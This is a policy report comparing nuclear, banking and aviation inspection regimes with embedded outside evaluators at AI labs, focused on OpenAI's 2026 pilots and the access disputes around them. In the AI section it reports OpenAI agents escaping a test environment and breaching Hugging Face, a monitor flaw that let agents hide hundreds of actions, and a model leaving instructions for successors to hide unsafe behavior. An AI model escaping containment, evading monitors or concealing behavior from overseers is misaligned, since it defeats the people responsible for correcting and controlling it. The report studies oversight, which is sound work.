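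If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm only when the missing amount exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors can go in either direction. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, it must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or about 264 kg. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

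The same calculation applies to Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan that is still not in commercial operation. Japanese power companies have estimated that it would separate 6.6 metric tons of plutonium a year at full capacity (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). The operator currently plans to separate less.

| Plant | Plutonium separated | 1% error | Loss detectable 95% of the time | Significant quantities |
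|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, round numbers | 8,000 kg a year | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| Rokkasho at design capacity | 6,600 kg a year | 66 kg | 218 kg | 27 |
| Rokkasho as planned for fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg a year | 32 kg | 106 kg | 13 |
| Rokkasho's planned first half-year | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |

Better instruments help, but even at 0.3 percent error, the large plant could lose 79 kg before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing. They would need an error of about 0.03 percent to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably.

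Inspectors can also check the balance more often. The large plant separates about 670 kg a month, so a 1 percent error is under 7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. The plant cannot stop and empty its pipes every month, so inspectors have to estimate what is inside while it runs, which adds error. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce a false alarm about every 20 months on average. Someone who took 2 kg a month could hide the theft in errors that repeat, such as those from a badly calibrated scale.

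In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goal at large reprocessing plants. He wrote the paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that opposed commercial plutonium.

### Seals, cameras and people on shift

The IAEA replies that accounting is only one of several checks. Inspectors study the plant's design and check the pipes during construction, before radiation makes much of the building inaccessible. Later they put seals on valves and stores, point cameras at the places where material could leave, and install instruments that record the level and density of the liquid in the tanks. In a concentrated solution of 250 grams per liter, 8 kg of plutonium takes up 32 liters. Measurement errors over a year could easily hide that much, but anyone diverting it would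 still have to draw it from a particular tank and take it out past the detectors, and both steps can leave traces.

This is a good answer, and the main reason to keep inspectors on site all the time. An unexplained drop in a tank could be a theft, an evaporation loss or a faulty sensor, and someone has to find out which while the evidence is fresh. It does not fully answer Miller, though. Nobody can calculate a camera's chance of catching a theft the way they can for a material balance, and seals cannot cover a route that the inspectors do not know about.

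In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts of its small Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg of plutonium short after about 25 years of operation. Further study attributed most of the gap to plutonium in the waste and to radioactive decay, but left 59 kg unexplained. The accounts alone could not show whether anyone had taken the material. Inspectors had been at the plant throughout, and their presence is part of the reason to believe that nobody did.

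A pipe in the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in northwest England, broke and leaked about 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. The fuel contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. The leak may have started in 2004, but staff discovered it only in April 2005, after the accounts had shown a discrepancy. Nobody had acted on earlier signs from instruments in the cell. The plutonium never left the building, but the monitoring that was supposed to compensate for slow accounting depended on someone interpreting the readings, as at Davis-Besse.

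### Rokkasho, La Hague and Sellafield

Japan Nuclear Fuel Ltd., a private company owned mainly by Japanese power utilities, built the Rokkasho plant to allow continuous inspection. While the plant reprocessed about 425 tons of fuel in tests between 2006 and 2008, inspectors from the IAEA and the Japanese government worked there around the clock. The IAEA and a Japanese safeguards organization share a laboratory on the site. Without it, inspectors would have to send radioactive samples to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and wait weeks for results.

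Euratom had already taken this approach at Europe's two big reprocessing sites, opening laboratories at Sellafield in 1999 and La Hague in 2000. Scientists from the Commission's research center in Karlsruhe traveled to both to analyze samples. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and made voluntary offers of their own, so Euratom did most of the inspecting. Britain has since left Euratom, and its own nuclear regulator took over domestic safeguards in 2021. Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022, while La Hague is still running.

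Rokkasho has yet to start. The company was supposed to finish the plant in 1997 but has postponed completion 27 times, according to Tuoi Tre News' *1,450 tons of spent nuclear fuel newly generated in Japan* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. In May 2026 Soichiro Miyashita, the governor of Aomori, where the plant stands, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman insisted that the date had not changed, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

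In June, Japan Nuclear Fuel finished presenting its case in the safety review of its reprocessing plant, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). On July 3, an official from the national energy agency told Aomori's governor, Miyashita, that the plant's completion might be delayed, and Miyashita asked for a more realistic schedule, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

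Even if the company meets its deadline, it will not recover any plutonium in the fiscal year ending that month, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). Under the company's January plan, the plant will separate its first 0.6 tons in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 3.2 tons a year in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Spent fuel pools at many Japanese reactors are already 80 to 90 percent full, so the utilities have a strong interest in opening the plant. Once it opens, the IAEA will need enough inspectors to cover every shift, possibly for decades.

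### Centrifuge plants and trade secrets

Most enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, which operators connect in groups called cascades. The uranium these plants normally make cannot go straight into a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it in cylinders, so there is less need for someone to be on site all day. Paragraph 80 also allows fewer inspection days, about 420 for a plant producing 500 tons of 4 percent uranium a year, counting only the product, compared with about 2,680 for the large plutonium plant.

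An operator could cheat by reconnecting the centrifuge cascades to make bomb-grade uranium, or by enriching uranium it had not declared. An inspector would want to see the cascades to check for either. But the companies guard their centrifuge designs closely, and the IAEA also has reason to keep them secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

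In 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology, including the United States and Japan, completed a compromise on inspections with the IAEA and Euratom. On regular visits, about once a month, inspectors weigh cylinders and check records and seals without entering the cascade halls. They can also ask to enter the halls without advance notice a limited number of times a year (4 to 12 at plants up to a certain size), and the operator must let them in within two hours.

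Inspectors follow an agreed route inside the plant, check the pipes for changes and test them with radiation detectors. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces for dust, because a laboratory can identify a single particle of highly enriched uranium. They do not see inside the centrifuges. Two hours' notice gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment or put away drawings, but probably not to rebuild the pipework and remove every particle. The Additional Protocol applies the same idea more widely under the name "managed access", which lets a government shield commercial secrets as long as the IAEA can still answer the question that prompted its visit.

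Rokkasho also has a centrifuge plant, where only one of seven cascades was running in early 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. A few surprise visits a year may well be enough there.

The best evidence that such visits work comes from a government plant, Fordow in Iran. In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced and found two cascades connected in a way Iran had not declared. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, above the 60 percent maximum Iran had declared. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations in enrichment. That September it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors from the country. Safeguards agreements let a government reject individual inspectors, so the IAEA could do little more than protest.

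## Outside evaluators working inside AI labs

The United States does not station government inspectors at frontier labs, and the nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access close to that of their own employees. By early December, OpenAI and one of its evaluators were arguing in public about whether the company had kept its promise.

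Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that they received shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. It points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company uses its new models internally long before release, and that a model could do serious damage there, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs and what staff do when something looks wrong. A tester who receives only the finished model cannot check any of this. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

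Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Similarly, the FAA learned that its paperwork audits were unlikely to reveal problems like Boeing's missing door-plug bolts.

### A pilot, two pledges and an accord

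OpenAI tried embedded evaluation on a small scale that summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. (METR separately investigated the Hugging Face breach.)

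In three weeks, the evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The findings are good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find problems a company has missed.

The terms for publication were much worse. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Because the company could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had, readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing.

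When Amodei made his proposal on September 12, he also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so and give evaluators "employee-like access".

The NRC's access rule also compares its inspectors with regular employees. This comparison is fairly easy to apply at a power plant, where access mostly involves doors, badges and records. At an AI company, employees get access largely through computer accounts for the source code, training data, training logs, unreleased models and internal chat system. They also learn a lot by talking to each other. A company can give outside evaluators some of this access and withhold the rest, and most of the later dispute concerned what OpenAI withheld.

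The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI describes what it agreed to as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a much smaller commitment than Altman's pledge, because an auditor could arguably assess controls from documents and a few scheduled interviews.

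When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought OpenAI was probably retreating from the pledge, though he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

### Anthropic's evaluators

METR's six researchers at Anthropic have what the press called employee-level access. On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his proposal would require companies to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. Government agencies or licensed private testers would also run compulsory tests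 of the most advanced models.

Amodei wants a law because a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. That applies to Anthropic as well. Its other voluntary steps can also differ from the rules it recommends. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

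### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire on November 16, just after California sued the company. The state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that, in his view, showed a loss of control.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff are to work on site and review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the tests that check whether a trained model deceives people, manipulates them or games its tasks to earn a reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

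- **Access:** Staff can use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also get selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
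- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Payment:** Transluce accepts none. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace.
- **Escalation:** Disagreements go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that is not enough.
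- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say so if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee gets the full version.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo worries most about those models, because their dangers may appear long before release. The public will therefore learn how well OpenAI's evaluations work on released models, but only the company and its board committee will see the results for internal ones. Transluce says the arrangement does not give it "employee-like" access. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 and plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

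According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's pilot is longer, and six of its people are to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. OpenAI had already reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

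Apollo can examine code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers. It can also query intermediate checkpoints to see when a behavior first appeared. But the agreement limits access to particular models, periods and claims. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten its intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavorable.

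METR has two assignments. The first is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can change its experiments as it learns more. It therefore appears to have more of a bank examiner's discretion than the other evaluators do. The second assignment is to test whether OpenAI's monitors can recognize such misbehavior, and its scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

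Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will watch training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behavior. They will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an organization that helps fix a model's training is poorly placed to tell the public whether the result is safe.

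### Beside a nuclear resident

The table compares the published terms of the Apollo and Transluce pilots with the position of an NRC resident inspector, whose access comes from 10 CFR 50.70.

| | NRC resident | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | Agreement with each evaluator |
| Length | Permanent post, up to seven years per person | Six weeks (Transluce), four months (Apollo) |
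| Who approves the person | The NRC | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Where they may look | Wherever a regular employee may go, without notice | Agreed models, periods and claims (Apollo); a handful of models and selected evaluations (Transluce) |
| Whom they may talk to | Any worker, in a private office if needed | Employees OpenAI has authorized (Apollo) |
| Public report | The NRC writes and publishes it | The evaluator writes it; OpenAI may request redactions |
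| If the two sides disagree | The NRC can fine the company or order a shutdown | Executives, then a board committee (Transluce) |
| Who pays | The NRC | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |

In length of stay alone, these evaluators are closer to the NRC's visiting teams than to its residents. Six weeks is probably enough to judge whether a set of tests is well designed, but it is too short to learn which managers play problems down or to notice that a regular report has stopped arriving. JPMorgan's examiners failed to notice a missing report even with far more time.

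OpenAI's right to approve staff is less unusual, since governments can also reject individual IAEA inspectors. Security screening makes sense when visitors will handle trade secrets, but a company could use it to keep out a difficult evaluator. Transluce's terms list the grounds on which OpenAI can screen people, which gives some protection against this.

The terms for disclosure have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, whereas Transluce and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's cuts affected their conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. Readers may still lack the evidence to check a finding, but the rights discourage OpenAI from cutting something important.

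### Talking to employees

The strongest complaints are about evaluators' conversations with employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects which employees the evaluators may talk to, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

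Even an authorized employee's statements are hard for Apollo to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Companies have a fair reason to want some such rule, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumors, but this one lets the company confirm or deny its own employee's account.

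Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In her view, employees help evaluators "find your blind spots". She also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

The history of the 737 MAX supports her point, since Boeing engineers' doubts about MCAS did not reach the FAA. An evaluator who can read only final documents and talk only to people the company has chosen could easily miss a similar warning.

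OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they can use an existing process to get company statements about what they learn informally. It also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers nevertheless called the conditions unacceptable.

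OpenAI has reason to be concerned about secrecy. AI companies worry that people working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, as CNA notes, citing Reuters. METR has staff at Anthropic and is also assessing OpenAI's models, so it will learn sensitive things about two competitors. Slack would be especially revealing because it mixes safety discussions with business plans and unreleased research. But bank examiners also see several competitors' secrets, under strict confidentiality rules. OpenAI could let evaluators use its devices to search the Slack channels of the teams they are assessing, as METR and Redwood did with its code.

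### What the evaluators want

OpenAI is right that no binding standard exists, but evaluators had published proposals before the pilots began. One is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its own pilot, which should make later pilots easier to compare with it. Readers can learn about poor conditions from a standard used this way, but it doesn't prevent a company from offering them.

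Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on September 30, 2026, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The paper warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Influence is the hardest of these for a private evaluator to secure. An evaluator may find a serious problem during training and have no say in whether training continues. Transluce's right to go to a board committee does not give it the power to stop a release.

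Apollo proposes to build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. It describes this as a minimal starting point, and many of its principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. For the OpenAI pilot there are four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
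3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Checking a claim that the company stated in advance has an advantage over a general inspection, because the company cannot easily redefine the claim after a bad result. The method also shows what access each claim requires. To check the claim about training incentives, Apollo needs the rewards and transcripts from training. To check the claim about internal use, it needs records of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them, which training data cannot replace.

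A claim that something never happened is much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear transcript of a model disabling its monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but supporting the claim requires a large sample. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts to disable a monitor, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 transcript in 1,000 contains one. But if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, they would have had only a 3 percent chance of finding one. Software can search far more transcripts, as long as it can recognize an attempt. If OpenAI provides transcripts from only one month or one team, the result applies only to that month or team. Limits on "models, periods and claims" therefore limit what Apollo can conclude.

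### One part of one model's training

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment to be "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo was now complaining that OpenAI was offering less than those terms.

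Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during talks. Elbadil (2026) reports that a technical employee at OpenAI said the "one part" was the complete training history of a frontier model.

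Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI had planned Apollo's assessment in two stages, and Apollo had planned separate reports on training incentives and on the other three claims. A full training history would be valuable for the report on training incentives because evaluators could follow a behavior from its first appearance. If Chen's "initial access" means the first stage, the dispute is mostly about when the rest will follow. If Meinke is right that OpenAI now regards this as the whole assessment, Apollo cannot say much about internal use or about whether monitors would detect subversion. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was too narrow to assess the claims, that it was less than OpenAI had announced in November, and that even the announcement had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

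Apollo's best leverage was publicity, much like the safety board's at weapons sites. Apollo's agreement let it describe the limits on its work, and it did so while those limits were still under negotiation. If a plant turned away an NRC resident inspector, the inspector would not need to publicize it, because the company would be breaking a federal rule.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has also argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organizations like Apollo. The government may well lack the staff. Apollo has the expertise, but in early December it was still negotiating for the access needed to apply it.

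## Legal hooks and candor duties compared

Apollo had to negotiate access with OpenAI because no law required the company to grant it. Inspectors in the older industries get their access through a license, a statute or a treaty. These legal bases differ in how much the inspector may see, how honest the firm has to be, and what happens if it refuses.

| Case | Legal hook | Access right | Candor duty | Penalty | Stop power |
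|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Operating license | Wherever an employee may go, without notice | Complete and accurate information; report significant dangers | Fines, loss of license, bans on individuals | NRC can order a shutdown |
| National banks | Charter | All the bank's affairs; officers under oath | No corrupt obstruction; little duty to volunteer | Fines, prison, loss of charter | Agency can end a practice or close the bank |
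| Aircraft makers | FAA certificates | Facilities and records tied to delegated work | Report unsafe conditions in approved products | Fines, loss of delegation | FAA can withhold certificates |
| Slaughterhouses | Grant of inspection | Every part of the plant, day or night | Show records; report unsafe meat that has shipped | Loss of inspection | Inspector can stop the line |
| Weapons sites | Statute for DOE, contract for its contractors | "Prompt and unfettered" for DOE; what the contract says for contractors | Secretary must cooperate fully | None | None |
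| Hercules | Treaty | The gate and the fence | Declare large shipments | Diplomatic protest, retaliation | None |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Treaty, then national law | Agreed points in the plant | Keep accounts and report them | National penalties; referral to the UN | None for the IAEA |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Contract | Agreed models, files and staff | Whatever the contract says | Bad publicity | None |

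Only the nuclear rules contain a general duty to give the regulator complete and accurate information. Bank examiners may see more of a firm than any other inspector, but banks mostly don't have to provide information until asked. The safety board's legal right of access is almost as wide as the NRC's, but DOE still withheld reports from it for most of 2026 because the board cannot impose penalties.

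### Why a license is the strongest hook

A company needs its license or charter before it can do business, so the government can make access one of the terms. If Constellation locked the two resident inspectors out of Clinton, the refusal itself would break the rules, and the NRC would not have to show that the reactor was dangerous or that the company was hiding something. The company would be risking the plant's income.

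American constitutional law gives another reason to prefer a license. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical company whose owner had turned him away. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know about the inspections when they enter the business. By 2015 it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. A frontier lab could argue that it belongs to none of them. Inspection warrants are easier to get than criminal ones, but needing a new one whenever the lab objected would make it hard for an inspector to work there continuously. A lab that had accepted access as a condition of its license would have a weaker case for refusing, although a court might still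 have to decide how much access a license can require.

Regulators hesitate to revoke a license because the consequences are so drastic, and firms know it. Closing a large bank hurts its customers, and shutting a reactor cuts a region's electricity supply. So the NRC also needs fines, and the Fed also needed a growth cap for Wells Fargo. A grant of inspection avoids part of this problem, because a slaughter line stops unless an inspector is present. Even so, Boar's Head kept its grant through 69 violations.

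A license also guarantees only what its terms contain, and the laws behind bank charters do not mention resident examiners.

### Contracts, treaties and delegation

A contract binds a firm only to what it agreed to and only until the contract ends. If the firm breaks it, the other side can sue, which takes years and usually yields money instead of access. Contracts have more force when the government is the customer. Hercules accepted Soviet inspectors partly because most of its Utah business was missile work.

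In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, to see how the government might get AI developers to protect their systems from theft and misuse. They rate standards set by Congress highest for legal force. Security conditions on federal sales come second, because they would reach only developers who want federal business, and overly strict terms might drive those developers away. Industry certification comes third, since a firm that stays out risks little more than its reputation. Their subject was security rather than resident inspectors, but the ranking should carry over, because labs could also opt out of a voluntary inspection program.

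Treaties bind governments, so a private factory has no duty to a foreign inspector until its own government imposes one. Part 75 of the NRC's regulations does this for American nuclear fuel plants, so the NRC can enforce the treaty's requirements through their licenses.

Delegation does not create a right of entry, since the designees already work for the firm. The FAA's main leverage over Boeing is that Boeing cannot sell an airplane without a certificate.

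### Lying to the person on site

Whatever the industry, three general federal crimes help protect a government inspector.

The broadest legal hook is 18 USC 1001, which punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully lies about a material fact, or conceals one by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The person does not have to be under oath. Prosecutors used this law against Geisen and Siemaszko over Davis-Besse.

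Keeping quiet is harder to prosecute than lying. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official, because no law had clearly required him to disclose what he left out. A candor duty like the one the NRC imposes creates the disclosure requirement that a concealment charge needs, and breaking the duty is also a violation in itself.

18 USC 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a proceeding pending before a federal agency. A formal NRC investigation would count as a proceeding, but a resident inspector's morning walk through the plant probably would not.

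18 USC 1519 makes it a crime to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal matter, including one that has not started yet. Congress passed it in 2002, after Enron's auditors shredded documents. In 2015 the Supreme Court limited it to things that store information, in a case about undersized fish thrown overboard. Training logs are plainly records, and a saved copy of a model probably qualifies too, since it is a file.

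| Law | Longest sentence | Government resident | Private evaluator under contract | Private auditor whose report goes to an agency by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001, false statements | 5 years in most cases | Covered | Normally not covered | Probably covered |
| 1505, obstructing proceedings | 5 years in most cases | Covered if a proceeding is pending | Not covered unless the lie also obstructs a federal proceeding | Covered if a proceeding is pending |
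| 1519, destroying records | 20 years | Covered | Covered only if the aim was to obstruct a federal matter | Probably covered |

Suppose a manager at a frontier lab tells an embedded evaluator that a monitor ran all summer, when in fact it was off for a month. No agency asked the question and none will base a decision on the answer, so the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, would not normally apply. The evaluator could publish its doubts, or perhaps sue for breach of contract. If federal law required the evaluator to report to an agency, the same lie would probably be a crime, since courts have upheld convictions for lies told to private companies that could affect a federal decision. Deleting the monitor's logs could be a crime in either case, but only if the manager meant to obstruct a federal matter, not just to mislead the evaluator.

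### No license to train a model

No American law requires a license to train an AI model, so the government has no operating permit that it could make conditional on access for inspectors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of December 2, 2026.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, labs already face something like a license, but without the published conditions or appeals that normally come with one.

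State laws are more explicit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This candor duty is narrower than the NRC's, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

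New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law requiring safety frameworks. ARI objects that these laws do not ensure that a framework is adequate, so a lab could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

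California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a different approach. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification was voluntary, so a lab could decline it and go without the protection. ARI does not include the bill in its count of state laws. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required published safety protocols and incident reports, and he plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith.

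### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It sorts developers by size, and larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional ones.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
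| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

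The auditor checks each year whether the lab follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether its precautions are good enough. Both get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The lab may require the auditor to review material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, so some auditors could work inside the lab for much of the year. But the lab chooses its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.

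Anyone who wanted to verify a very large lab's safety would need a license from a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. A lab would only have to register, by filing its owners, addresses and contact people and paying a fee, and the bill gives no grounds for rejecting a registration. The fine for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 percent of what the smallest covered developer spends on AI in an average year. The fine for refusing a verifier access is up to $1 million a day. For a developer that only just counts as very large, that would be about 11 percent of its AI spending, a serious penalty, but one it could pay and keep operating.

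The bill has no general requirement that what a developer tells the verifier be accurate and complete. It does bar a developer from knowingly putting inaccurate statements in its model reports, and from misrepresenting or omitting anything material in its official response to a verifier. Lies to the verifier would probably still fall under 18 USC 1001, because the verifier's report goes straight to the under secretary.

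The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals on a new finding. A verifier that discovers such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on these grounds, so it would end the kind of informal blocking that ARI describes.

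Senators discussed going further in September. Under a draft described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The auditors would be public officials whom the lab could not choose, and Section 1001 would plainly cover lies to them. Testing products is still a narrower job than supervising a company from inside, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

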